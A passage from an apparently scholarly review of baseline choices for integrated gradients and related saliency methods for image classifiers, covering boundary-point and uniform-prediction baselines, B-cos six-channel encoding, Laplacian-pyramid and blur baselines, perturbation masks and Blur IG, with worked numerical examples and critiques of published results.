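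An optional factor shrinks the steps over time to prevent endless loops. Morasso and colleagues offer a proof that the search halts only at the boundary, but they don't show that it always gets there. With shrinking steps, it could stall first.

They tested the method on four synthetic datasets, including a spiral with two features and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of the 5,290 features were informative. On the two datasets with two features, their boundary points matched the boundary found by SplineCAM, an exact method that works only in two dimensions. They also report that using the nearest boundary point as the baseline produced only positive attributions, while distant baselines produced both positive and negative ones. A path from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times, and the gradients at each crossing enter the sum.

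The shortest line from an input to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, which is also the direction of the gradient there. Each feature's change therefore has the same sign as its slope, so their product, the attribution, can't be negative. This is convenient for reading every attribution as support for the predicted class, but it doesn't show that the map is accurate. The paper's only numerical table reports the accuracy of the classifiers, not the quality of the explanations.

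The method has a more serious drawback in the contrast example. Suppose a classifier detects an object when the contrast exceeds 0.3, and the background and the object are one feature each. The nearest boundary point to $(0.8, 0.2)$ is $(0.65, 0.35)$, and IG gives each feature 0.15. This baseline is a faded copy of the picture, with the object still visible. For any linear classifier, the line to the nearest boundary point has the same direction for every input, so the relative attributions are the same for every picture the classifier puts in a given class. The map describes the classifier's weights but gives little information about how this picture's particular values contributed.

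With photographs, the nearest boundary point could look identical to the original, because changes too small for people to see often change a network's prediction. The condition about staying within the data is meant to exclude such points. The search moves towards training examples to meet this condition, but a mixture of several photographs is not a typical photograph either. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synthetic data. A classifier with 1,000 classes also has many boundaries to choose from.

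Martino and Tschiatschek handle many classes by defining the reference as a list of probabilities. Like *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, they take "no information" to mean that the model gives every class the same probability, or 1/1,000 for a network with 1,000 classes. The algorithm creates the baseline image itself by starting at the photograph and changing it until the prediction is as close to uniform as it can get.

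The algorithm first computes a route of intermediate predictions. It takes the square root of each probability, which turns a prediction into a point on a sphere, and follows the shortest arc to the uniform prediction. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway point is about 0.72 and 0.28. The algorithm then changes the pixels in small steps so that the model's prediction follows this route. The size of each step is limited by how much the prediction should change and how far the pixels move, and two further terms discourage speckled changes. For each pixel, the algorithm multiplies the gradient by the pixel's change at every step and adds up the results. It then reverses all the signs, because the path runs from the photograph to the reference.

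The team compared the method with ten others on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. The method did best on a test that restores pixels to a blurred copy in order of attribution and checks whether the share of attribution restored stays close to the share of the model's confidence regained. On this test, it had the highest average score on five of the six networks. It scored 0.597 on ResNet-18, against 0.443 for ordinary IG. A method that blurs the image gradually did better on the simpler tests that ignore the size of the attributions.

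The neutral reference probably did not produce this advantage. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed the two smoothing terms that suppress speckle and tuned the method again, the ResNet-18 score fell to 0.399, and the method scored below ordinary IG on five of the six networks. In one example without these terms or the geometric correction to the steps, the prediction became much less certain while the picture still looked almost the same. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the assumption about images that the smoothing terms express.

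The algorithm also doesn't always reach its reference. The team measured the remaining gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. For the network ResNet-50, the gap averaged 2.4 even without the limit on pixel movement, equivalent to a prediction spread evenly over about 90 classes instead of 1,000. The main experiments used the limit, which tends to widen the gap. Completeness holds only relative to the image actually reached, up to numerical error, and that image is different for each photograph. The computation took between 5 and 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps, for example 55 seconds per image instead of 3 on ResNet-18. A faster variant that tracks only the explained class against all the others avoids the slowest calculations.

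Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the idea that the output should determine the baseline and defend the all-zero, black image. They concede that black doesn't give a neutral output, since an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for it, so they take whatever the model returns for black as the starting point. They consider the reverse procedure, finding an input that produces a chosen output, almost impossible for a deep network. The two search methods show that this claim is too strong for small classifiers, though the gaps on ImageNet networks give it some support. Their positive argument for black, that people and models both understand images through pixel values with an implicit baseline of 0, is weaker because zero is black only under some encodings.

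### An encoding in which zero is not a colour

The remaining proposal changes the encoding itself. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, give their networks six numbers per pixel instead of three:

$$[r,\ g,\ b,\ 1-r,\ 1-g,\ 1-b]$$

Black becomes $(0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$, white becomes $(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$, and mid-grey becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The six numbers add up to 3 for every colour. The all-zero input does not represent any colour, because its red value would have to be both 0 and 1.

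The reason for this encoding lies in how these networks explain themselves. Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit scales its weights $w$ to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and reduces its output when the input points in a different direction from the weights:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \times |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

For an input of length 1 at an angle of 60° to the weights, the output is 0.5 if $B = 1$ and 0.25 if $B = 2$. Training the network to give large outputs for the correct class therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images. The units have no bias terms, and for any given image the whole network amounts to a single table of weights $W(x)$, so the output is $W(x)\,x$. A pixel's contribution is the sum of its channel values, each multiplied by its weight in this table.

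Users don't choose a baseline here, but multiplying by the input makes zero the implicit baseline, as in gradient times input. With three channels from 0 to 1, a black pixel would contribute nothing whatever its weights, and Böhle and colleagues expect that training would favour bright regions. Six channels give a black pixel as much signal as a white one. The all-zero input can also produce a neutral output. In Böhle and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it gives each class a probability of 0.1.

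Black and white are on an equal footing, but greys are not quite. A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, which for a single pixel is about 1.73 for black or white and 1.22 for mid-grey. The encoding also doesn't determine how to divide the credit between parts of a picture. In a greyscale version with two channels, brightness $p$ for the background becomes $(p, 1-p)$ and brightness $q$ for the object becomes $(q, 1-q)$. Three different sets of weights in a simple linear model all compute the contrast $p - q$ for every possible picture:

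| Weights on $p$, $1-p$, $q$, $1-q$ | Background's share | Object's share | Same as a baseline of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | black |
| 0, −1, 0, 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | white |
| 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | grey |

The shares are for the usual picture, with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$. The three models give the same output for every image but different explanations, because they divide weight differently between a channel and its complement. In a B-cos network, training determines this division by pushing the weights to resemble the input. The encoding therefore removes the built-in preference for bright pixels, and the implicit reference colour then depends on what the network has learned.

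This pressure is part of the network's design, so to use the remedy on an existing three-channel classifier, the developer has to replace the ordinary layers, remove the bias terms and train the network with six input channels. Böhle and colleagues trained most of their convolutional networks on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data, and some for 600. The networks lose little accuracy. The strongest classify more than 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and on CIFAR-10 a network with $B = 2$ reached 93.2%, against 93.0% for a conventional ResNet-56. Their vision transformers add a learned position code to each patch of the image. Part of the output comes from that code, so the pixel contributions no longer account for all of it.

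## How fixing the coarse scale layers gives a blurred baseline

Another common choice is the blur baseline, a blurred copy of the image being explained. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls it attractive because it matches people's intuition about missing information in images. Unlike a uniform colour, it keeps some of the image's information. Splitting the image into coarse and fine layers shows what it keeps and how it relates to the mean colour and the all-zero input.

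### Splitting an image into scale layers

A scale layer is the part of an image that holds detail of one size. The classic way to compute such layers is the Laplacian pyramid, which *The Laplacian Pyramid as a Compact Image Code* (Burt and Adelson, 1983) proposed for compressing images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so subtracting a blurred copy from an image leaves mostly small numbers, which take less space to store.

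Slightly blurring the image removes its finest detail, and subtracting this blurred copy from the image leaves only that detail, which forms one layer. Blurring the copy again and subtracting the result from the first copy gives a layer of somewhat coarser detail. After several rounds, only a very blurred picture remains, with the overall colours and the broadest shapes, and this becomes the coarsest layer.

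The pyramid also shrinks the picture as it goes. After each blur, the computer drops every other row and column, so each copy has a quarter of the pixels of the one before. Before subtracting, it enlarges the small copy again. If $G_0$ is the image and $G_1, G_2, \dots$ are the smaller copies, the layers are

$$L_k = G_k - \mathrm{expand}(G_{k+1})$$

The computer rebuilds the image by adding each difference to the enlarged smaller copy, $G_k = L_k + \mathrm{expand}(G_{k+1})$, starting from the smallest copy. The result is exact for any kind of blur, because whatever the blur loses goes into the difference. The textbook chapter *Linear pyramids and wavelets* rebuilds a photograph this way with a largest error of about $10^{-16}$, due to rounding. If the computer enlarges every layer to full size first, the layers add up to the image.

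*Wavelets for Computer Graphics* (Stollnitz, DeRose and Salesin, 1995) uses an image of four pixels with the values 9, 7, 3 and 5. The blur here averages the first two pixels and the last two, which gives 8 and 4, so the blurred copy is 8, 8, 4, 4. Subtracting it from the image leaves +1, −1, −1, +1. Averaging 8 and 4 gives 6, and subtracting 6 from each pixel of the blurred copy leaves +2, +2, −2, −2.

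| Layer | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steps | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Detail | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Stollnitz and colleagues store the same information as four numbers: the mean (6), the size of the steps (2), and one detail value for each pair (1 and −1).

### From fixed layers to a baseline

To use the layers in an explanation, treat the values in the fine layers as the features and leave the coarse layers at their true values. Write $b$ for the sum of the fixed coarse layers and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ for the free fine ones, so that

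$$x = b + d_1 + \dots + d_n$$

Zero is a natural baseline for the free layers because a value in a fine layer measures how much a pixel differs from the coarser copy. Setting every $d_k$ to zero leaves $x' = b$, which is a blurred copy of the input.

In the four-pixel example, the baseline depends on how many layers the user fixes:

| Fixed layers | Baseline | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and steps | 8, 8, 4, 4 | the image, blurred |
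| Mean | 6, 6, 6, 6 | the image's mean colour everywhere |
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | the colour that zero stands for |

The blurred image, the mean colour and the zero input are therefore three settings of one choice, namely how many layers to fix. (Fixing all of them makes the baseline equal to the image, and every attribution is then zero.)

Only the last row depends on the input encoding. Suppose a developer subtracts 10 from every pixel, so the image becomes −1, −3, −7, −5. The mean becomes −4, but the steps and the detail stay the same, because a constant cancels when one pixel is subtracted from another. The baselines in the first two rows become −2, −2, −6, −6 and −4, −4, −4, −4, which are still the same pictures. The zero input is now the colour that used to have the value 10, which is brighter than anything in the image. Zero in a fine layer therefore means "no detail" in either encoding,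 but the colour represented by zero in the mean layer depends on the encoding. A shift that varies from pixel to pixel, such as the checkerboard of Kindermans and colleagues, also alters the fine layers. Blurring the original image file before any preprocessing keeps such a shift from affecting the baseline.

For photographs, software normally uses a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights fall with distance at a rate set by the width $\sigma$, in pixels. The blurred copy $b$ and the remainder $x - b$ are also two layers that add up to the image, so the derivation holds for any width and doesn't need a full pyramid. Increasing $\sigma$ moves the baseline from the first row of the table towards the second, where every pixel has the mean colour. Reaching the third row would also require setting the mean to zero, which blurring doesn't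 do. Near the border, the blur should average only over pixels inside the image, as the formula in Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, does. If the software fills the outside with zeros instead, the colour of zero mixes back into the baseline along the edges.

### Integrated gradients over the free layers

Someone could run integrated gradients (IG) on the layers instead of the pixels, starting each free layer at zero and raising it to its true value. At the point $\alpha$ of this path, the layers have the values $\alpha d_k$ and the rebuilt image is

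$$b + \alpha(d_1 + \dots + d_n) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$$

This is the blend pixel IG uses when the blurred image is its baseline, so the classifier receives the same images in both cases.

The attributions agree too. With full-size layers, raising the value of any layer at pixel $i$ by a small amount raises pixel $i$ by the same amount, so the slope for the layer value is the slope for the pixel. Write $\bar g_i$ for the average of this slope along the path. Layer $k$ contributes $d_{k,i}\,\bar g_i$ at pixel $i$, and adding up the layers gives

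$$\sum_k d_{k,i}\,\bar g_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\bar g_i = \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

If a model multiplies the first two pixels, $F(x) = x_1 x_2$, and we fix only the mean, the output is 63 for the image and 36 for the baseline. Along the path from baseline to image, pixel 1 rises from 6 to 9 and pixel 2 from 6 to 7, so the output's average slope is 6.5 for pixel 1 and 7.5 for pixel 2.

| | Steps | Detail | Pixel attribution |
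|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 × 6.5 = 13 | 1 × 6.5 = 6.5 | 19.5 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 × 7.5 = 15 | −1 × 7.5 = −7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 28 | −1 | 27 |

The split shows that pixel 2 gets a modest 7.5 because its coarse and fine parts have opposite signs and partly cancel, which the pixel map hides. Computing the split takes little extra computation, since it only requires multiplying the same average gradients by each layer separately. The split holds only if all the free layers grow together. A gradually increasing blur follows a different path because it removes them one after another.

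### What the fixed layers cost

A fixed layer has the same value at both ends of the path, so it gets no credit, however much it contributes to the output. Running the same model with the three baselines shows how much this can affect the explanation.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 63 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 36 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 27 |
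| 8, 8, 4, 4 | 64 | 7.5 | −8.5 | −1 |

The model gives a high output because the left half of the picture is bright, and the blurred copy has the same bright half. Blurring raises the output slightly, from 63 to 64. The attributions from the blur baseline explain only the original output minus the blurred output, which is −1, so they leave out the effect of the brightness that produced the 64.

In a photograph, the fixed layers carry the overall colours and broad shapes. Suppose a classifier gives the class "orange" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of an orange and 0.85 for the blurred version, because an orange disc is enough. The attributions then add up to the difference of 0.05, and the map is correct as an explanation of that difference. But the map may highlight the pitted texture of the peel, and a reader could conclude that the classifier recognises oranges by their peel when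 it mostly relies on colour.

This is a problem whenever the model still recognises the blurred image. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, require a baseline whose score for the explained class is close to the lowest possible, and list a highly blurred version of the image as one option. Blurring doesn't guarantee a low score, so users have to check the model's output for each photograph. They can widen the blur until the score is low enough, but the blur width will then differ between photographs.

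No single blur width suits all pictures, because the effect of a blur depends on the size of the object. Blurring a dog 200 pixels across with a width of 10 pixels gives the same result, apart from scale, as blurring a dog 100 pixels across with a width of 5. A fixed width can therefore erase a small object while leaving a large one recognisable. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used $\sigma = 20$ in its tests and describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

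### Regions that blur barely changes

Blur also barely changes smooth regions, because each baseline pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours. A pixel that resembles its neighbours may therefore get less attribution than one that stands out. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* criticises the blur baseline for favouring fine detail in this way.

The contrast model shows the effect on a row of eight pixels, with four background pixels of 0.8 followed by four object pixels of 0.2. Its output is again 0.6, and every pixel matters equally. Blurring by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours (and repeating the end pixels at the borders) gives

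$$0.8,\ 0.8,\ 0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2$$

Only the two pixels at the boundary have changed. The output for the blurred row is 0.5, and IG gives each boundary pixel 0.05 and the other six pixels zero. This map looks like the output of an edge detector, although the model contains none, and a reader who didn't know which blur the user had chosen could easily conclude that the model relies on outlines. With the row's mean colour of 0.5 as the baseline, each of the eight pixels gets 0.075.

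A blurred baseline can also miss regions that aren't uniform. *Linear pyramids and wavelets* points out that the fine layers are zero wherever brightness changes at a steady rate, and that smooth areas such as skies, walls, skin and out-of-focus backgrounds make up most of a typical photograph. A clear sky that gradually pales towards the horizon therefore gets almost no attribution from a moderately blurred baseline, even if the classifier uses it to recognise aeroplanes. While a single-colour baseline fails on pixels of one colour, a blurred baseline fails on pixels of any colour that are close to their local average.

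A wider blur reduces this problem inside large smooth regions because it averages in pixels from outside them. But it also brings the baseline closer to the mean colour, and pixels of that colour get zero attribution. Changing the width therefore changes which pixels are affected but doesn't eliminate the problem.

### Masks that blur part of the image

Blur became a popular way to remove information through Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, whose method looks for the smallest region that an image can lose before the classifier stops recognising it. Its mask $m$ keeps a pixel where the value is 1 and deletes it where the value is 0. If $\Phi(x; m)$ is the partly deleted image and $f_c$ is the probability of the class, the method solves

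$$\min_m\ \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

The first term penalizes each deleted pixel, and the second penalizes any remaining confidence in the class. Fong and Vedaldi start with a mask that deletes a disc in the middle of the image and optimize it over 300 gradient steps.

They compare three ways of deleting a pixel: replacing it with an average colour, replacing it with noise, and blurring it with a width of up to 10 pixels. They prefer blur mainly because a search that is free to change the image can find patterns that confuse the network instead of removing the object. A constant colour or noise makes this easier because both can create sharp contrasts. In one example, a mask that used a constant colour put unnatural edges into the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Blur removes contrast, which makes such patterns harder to create. Blur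 alone wasn't enough, so they also learned the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, penalised irregular shapes and shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step.

(The printed formula for the blur version sets the width to $\sigma_0 m$, which blurs most where the mask is 1, opposite to the other two versions. Fong and colleagues write $\sigma_{\max}(1 - m)$ in the 2019 paper, which fits the description.)

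Fong and Vedaldi turned masks they had learned with blur into simple on-off shapes and used them to edit 5,000 ImageNet photographs with all three kinds of deletion. The class score dropped quickly with each kind, so the masks are unlikely to exploit only some peculiarity of blurred images. A search with another kind of deletion could still have found different regions.

The fixed layers still have a drawback, which complicates one of Fong and Vedaldi's best-known examples. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand did lower the score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the network had learned to associate the label with spoons, and the training images they looked at did seem to contain more spoons than jars. But blurring a jar of chocolate sauce leaves a brown patch, while blurring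 a thin spoon removes most of what identifies it. The choice of blur could therefore explain part of the difference, and replacing both objects with an unrelated colour would be a useful check.

Fong and Vedaldi also use the fully blurred image to measure a mask's success. They report the drop in score that the mask causes as a percentage of the drop caused by blurring the whole image. Suppose the original photograph scores 0.90 and the fully blurred one scores 0.60. A mask that achieves 99% suppression on this scale still leaves a probability of about 0.60. Their *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* use the same scale to choose the starting disc, and if no disc reaches 99%, the search begins with the whole image blurred.

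They also tried blur in ordinary occlusion and measured the result with the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring point of a saliency map lies on the labelled object. On about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, that point fell on the object 45.4% of the time with blurred discs and 44.5% with grey squares. The gain is small, and blur may have contributed little or nothing to it, because the discs also had a different shape and softer edges.

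The 2019 method reverses the task. It fixes the area of the mask, for example at 10% of the picture, and looks for the region of that size that keeps the class score highest when everything else is blurred. The paper's figures show the masked area in black for clarity, but the network received a blurred version, so it also had the colours and broad shapes of everything around the visible patch. The black frame can mislead readers into thinking that the network needed only that patch. Qi and colleagues give an example in which 2.3% of the pixels were sharp and the rest were blurred, and the network still gave "Pomeranian" a probability of 82.9%. Without the score of the fully blurred photograph, we can't tell how much of that probability came from the sharp pixels and how much came from a blurred, dog-shaped patch.

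*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reused both the width of 10 pixels and the 28 by 28 mask. Fong and Vedaldi's only stated reason for choosing this width was that it "yields a significantly blurred image".

### Fading to a blurred image or blurring by degrees

In a fade, a mask value of 1/2 makes the pixel an equal mixture of its original value and its value in the fully blurred image. In graded blurring, which Fong and colleagues use, the same mask value blurs the pixel at half the maximum width. To do this quickly, they prepare a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image and take each pixel from the copy that matches its mask value. They call the stack a perturbation pyramid, but it holds blurred copies of the whole image, not the differences that make up a Laplacian pyramid.

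The four-pixel image, with its mean colour as the fully blurred version, shows how a fade differs from graded blurring. IG from a blur baseline uses a fade. Halfway through the fade, the image is 7.5, 6.5, 4.5, 5.5, with the steps and the detail both at half their size. Halfway through graded blurring, it is 8, 8, 4, 4, with the steps intact and the detail gone.

Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) compared the two in *Ablation Path Saliency*. Their method looks for a sequence of masks that gradually replaces the photograph with a baseline, usually a blurred copy. Each pixel can only move towards the baseline, and the replaced area must grow at a steady rate. The simplest version searches for the sequence that keeps the average probability of the class as high as possible, so the regions replaced last are the ones the classifier depends on. Integrated gradients (IG) follows a special case in which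 every pixel fades at the same rate.

The version in the comparison searches for two sequences at once and pushes them to resemble each other. One keeps the class for as long as possible, and the other loses it as early as possible. The table gives this version's pointing-game scores in per cent for a ResNet-50 classifier on 100 photographs from COCO and 100 from VOC, another collection with labelled objects. "Difficult" photographs contain small objects and more than one class.

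| Photographs | Fade to a blurred image | Graded blurring |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 48.3 | 39.5 |
| COCO, difficult | 34.8 | 26.5 |
| VOC, all | 72.2 | 75.2 |
| VOC, difficult | 47.5 | 47.1 |

Sagemüller and Verdier conclude that fading works better. The COCO results support this, but graded blurring did better on VOC as a whole. The samples are small, and the two runs also used slightly different mask smoothing, 7 pixels for the fade and 8 for graded blurring, so the results are weak evidence for a general rule. Sagemüller and Verdier tentatively suggest that the search with graded blurring starts from images without any of the finest detail, and the classifier may respond very differently to those than to the photograph. A fade keeps a weakened copy of every layer until the end.

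Fading also has a problem, which they illustrate with a person half-blended into a picture of a hallway. People see a ghost rather than a person who is 50% present, so their algorithm pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. The problem is probably milder with a blurred baseline than with an unrelated photograph, because the image and its blurred copy have the same layout and a mixture of the two looks more like soft focus than a double exposure.

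There is even less evidence on how wide the blur should be. Sagemüller and Verdier point out that the baseline makes up much of the input along most of the path, so it is bound to affect the result. They show paths for two examples with blur baselines of different widths and describe the results as notably, though not fundamentally, different, but they give no scores for this comparison. They did measure the effect of another blur, the filter that smooths the masks. With little smoothing, many paths had suspiciously high scores, a sign that the search had found patterns that fool the classifier. These paths disappeared at a filter size of 5 pixels, and the pointing-game score was highest at 7. These measurements don't show how wide the baseline blur should be, so users still have to choose its width without a tested rule.

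## Blurring gradually instead of choosing one blur

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, use many blur widths instead of choosing one. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), starts from a very blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, collecting gradients at each step. They claim this removes the need for a baseline parameter for images and sounds.

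### A path of blurred copies

Write $z(x, y)$ for the value of the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$ of the explained image. Blurring the image by an amount $\alpha$ gives

$$L(x, y, \alpha) = \frac{1}{\pi\alpha} \sum_{m,\,n} z(x-m,\ y-n)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2+n^2}{\alpha}\right)$$

The offsets $m$ and $n$ run over all whole numbers, positive and negative, and the exponential gives near pixels more weight than distant ones. This is an ordinary Gaussian blur with $\alpha = 2\sigma^2$, so a width of 3 pixels corresponds to $\alpha = 18$. As $\alpha$ shrinks to 0, $L$ becomes the image itself. The attribution of a pixel is

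$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(x, y) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(x, y, \alpha)}\, \frac{\partial L(x, y, \alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output. The first factor is the rate at which the output rises as this pixel of the blurred copy rises. The second is the rate at which the pixel itself changes with the blur. In ordinary integrated gradients (IG), the second factor is the same all along the path, which is why it can stand outside the integral.

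A computer can't start from unlimited blur, so the user sets a largest amount $\alpha_{\max}$ and a number of steps $s$:

1. Blur the image by each of the amounts $\alpha_i = i\,\alpha_{\max}/s$, for $i$ from 1 to $s$.
2. Run the model on each blurred copy and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the copy's pixels.
3. Estimate how fast each pixel changes at that amount of blur by comparing copies with slightly different amounts.
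4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 pixel by pixel, add up the products over all the copies, and multiply by $-\alpha_{\max}/s$.

(The minus sign is needed because the path runs from much blur to little. The paper omits it from the sum, and prints $x^2+y^2$ in the exponent of the blur where it should have $m^2+n^2$.)

Equal steps in $\alpha$ produce very unequal steps in width. With a largest width of 35 pixels and 200 steps, the sharpest blurred copy has a width of about 2.5 pixels and is the only one with a width below 3. Equal steps in width would produce 17 such copies.

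The four-pixel image 9, 7, 3, 5 and the model that multiplies its first two pixels show how the path affects the attributions. Suppose the blur first averages each pair of pixels and then averages all four. Blur IG follows these steps in reverse.

| Stretch of the path | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 to 8, 8, 4, 4 | 2 × 7 = 14 | 2 × 7 = 14 | 28 |
| 8, 8, 4, 4 to 9, 7, 3, 5 | 1 × 7.5 = 7.5 | −1 × 8.5 = −8.5 | −1 |
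| Whole path | 21.5 | 5.5 | 27 |
| Straight fade from 6, 6, 6, 6 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 27 |

The two paths have the same endpoints, so their totals agree, but the gradual one moves 2 units of credit from pixel 2 to pixel 1. Completeness also holds for each stretch of the path, so the attributions collected between two amounts of blur add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those amounts. A user can therefore find out how sharp an image has to be before the model recognises it. Xu and colleagues did this for two ImageNet classes. Most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" accumulated as the blur width fell from 6 to 3 pixels, and most of that for "Maltese dog" between 3 and 0. Photographers frame bridges and dogs at similar sizes in ImageNet, so the difference probably comes from the fine detail that separates one breed from another.

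### Does the path create new detail?

Removing a feature tells us about its importance only if the removal doesn't add something else. If it does, the score may change because the model has detected a different object. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues use a condition from scale-space theory, the study of images at many levels of blur. The condition, called causality, is that as the blur increases, a local peak of brightness never gets brighter and a local valley never gets darker.

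Gaussian blur meets this condition because it spreads brightness in the same way that heat spreads through metal:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \tfrac{1}{4} \nabla^2 L$$

The symbol $\nabla^2 L$ is the curvature of the brightness. It is never positive at a peak or negative in a valley, so blurring never raises a peak or deepens a valley. Xu and colleagues compare three paths for a one-dimensional picture with brightness $x^2 + 1$, whose only valley has the value 1. A blur of width $\sigma$ changes the brightness to $x^2 + 1 + \sigma^2$, which raises the valley to $1 + \sigma^2$. Halfway through a fade to black, the brightness is $(x^2 + 1)/2$, so the valley has darkened to 0.5, but no new valley has formed. A fade to random noise adds new peaks and valleys, to which Xu and colleagues attribute stray marks in noise-baseline maps, for example around a starfish.

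They also cite a theorem that the Gaussian is the only blur that satisfies causality, treats both axes and both directions alike, changes continuously with its width, and gives the same family of pictures whether it is applied once or several times in a row.

Blurring can create a new peak without violating causality. For example, a bright patch may be joined to a dimmer one by a thin bridge whose brightness falls steadily from the first to the second. The dimmer patch is not a peak, because the image gets brighter along the bridge away from it. Blurring dims the thin bridge faster than the patches, so the dimmer patch becomes a peak, although no existing peak has got brighter.

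The condition also constrains only the pixels, not the model's response to them. When Xu and colleagues blurred a lemon, their classifier's most common wrong label was "ping-pong ball". The blur had only removed texture, but it still raised the score for another object, which the safeguard was meant to prevent.

### Results on photographs, retinas and sounds

Xu and colleagues used these wrong labels to compare how natural the paths are. They took 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes and recorded the model's last wrong label before the path reached the photograph. They then measured the distance between the wrong and right labels in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "Maltese" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG from random noise. Their test of whether the true difference exceeds 0.25 was narrowly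 significant, with a statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660. One weakness of the measure is that it captures similarity in meaning rather than appearance. For lemons, the noise path scored better, although its most common wrong label was "jackfruit".

A second test checked whether the maps highlight the regions people had marked. It used Inception-v1 on 9,684 ImageNet photographs with boxes around the objects, and a diabetic retinopathy classifier on 141 retinal photographs with outlined lesions. AUC is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked region scores higher than a random pixel outside it. F1 is high if the highlighted area covers the marked region and little outside it.

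| Method | ImageNet AUC | ImageNet F1 | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.285 |
| GradCAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| IG, random noise | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| IG, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, black and white averaged | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

XRAI adds up IG attributions over segments of the picture, and GradCAM produces a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Both did better than Blur IG on ImageNet, where the marked regions are large boxes. Blur IG beat all three versions of IG there, but changing the baseline colours can make a bigger difference than switching to Blur IG. Adding a white baseline to the black one raised the AUC by 0.019, and switching from that pair to Blur IG raised it by another 0.009. Xu and colleagues say that Blur IG does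 better on the retinal task. Its AUC is the highest there, by 0.003, but its F1 is lower than that of every version of IG.

None of these comparisons includes a straight fade from a blurred copy, so they can't separate the effect of the gradual path from the effect of starting blurred. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does include one. On a test that adds and removes pixels in order of attribution, ordinary IG scored about 0.16 from black and 0.30 from a blurred copy, and Blur IG scored 0.31. The blurred start seems to account for most of Blur IG's gain over ordinary IG from black.

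The evidence from individual pictures is also mixed. For a container that Inception-ResNet-v2 correctly labelled "eggnog", only Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while GradCAM and IG highlighted the top. Xu and colleagues then found that the model called similar containers without a label "water jug". This test is better evidence than overlap with a box because it shows what the model responds to. In a retinal photograph, IG from noise highlighted both the lesions and a bright spot caused by the camera, while Blur IG highlighted only the lesions. Xu and colleagues count the spot as an error of IG, but a classifier can depend on a camera fault, and then a correct map should show it. They didn't report removing the spot to check whether the classifier depended on it.

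For sound, the input was a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and the model recognised 635 kinds of audio event. As the blur increased, its prediction for a violin recording changed from violin to synthesizer, singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. For the class "violin", the attributions of the upper and lower frequencies were in the ratio 19 to −1, and for "music" the ratio was −33 to 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different frequencies for the two classes. If both ratios are in the same order, though, the attributions for "music" add up to a negative number. By completeness, the blurred starting point then scored higher for music than the original spectrogram did, and the map for that class mostly shows the evidence for music that was lost as the spectrogram was sharpened.

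### Where the path starts

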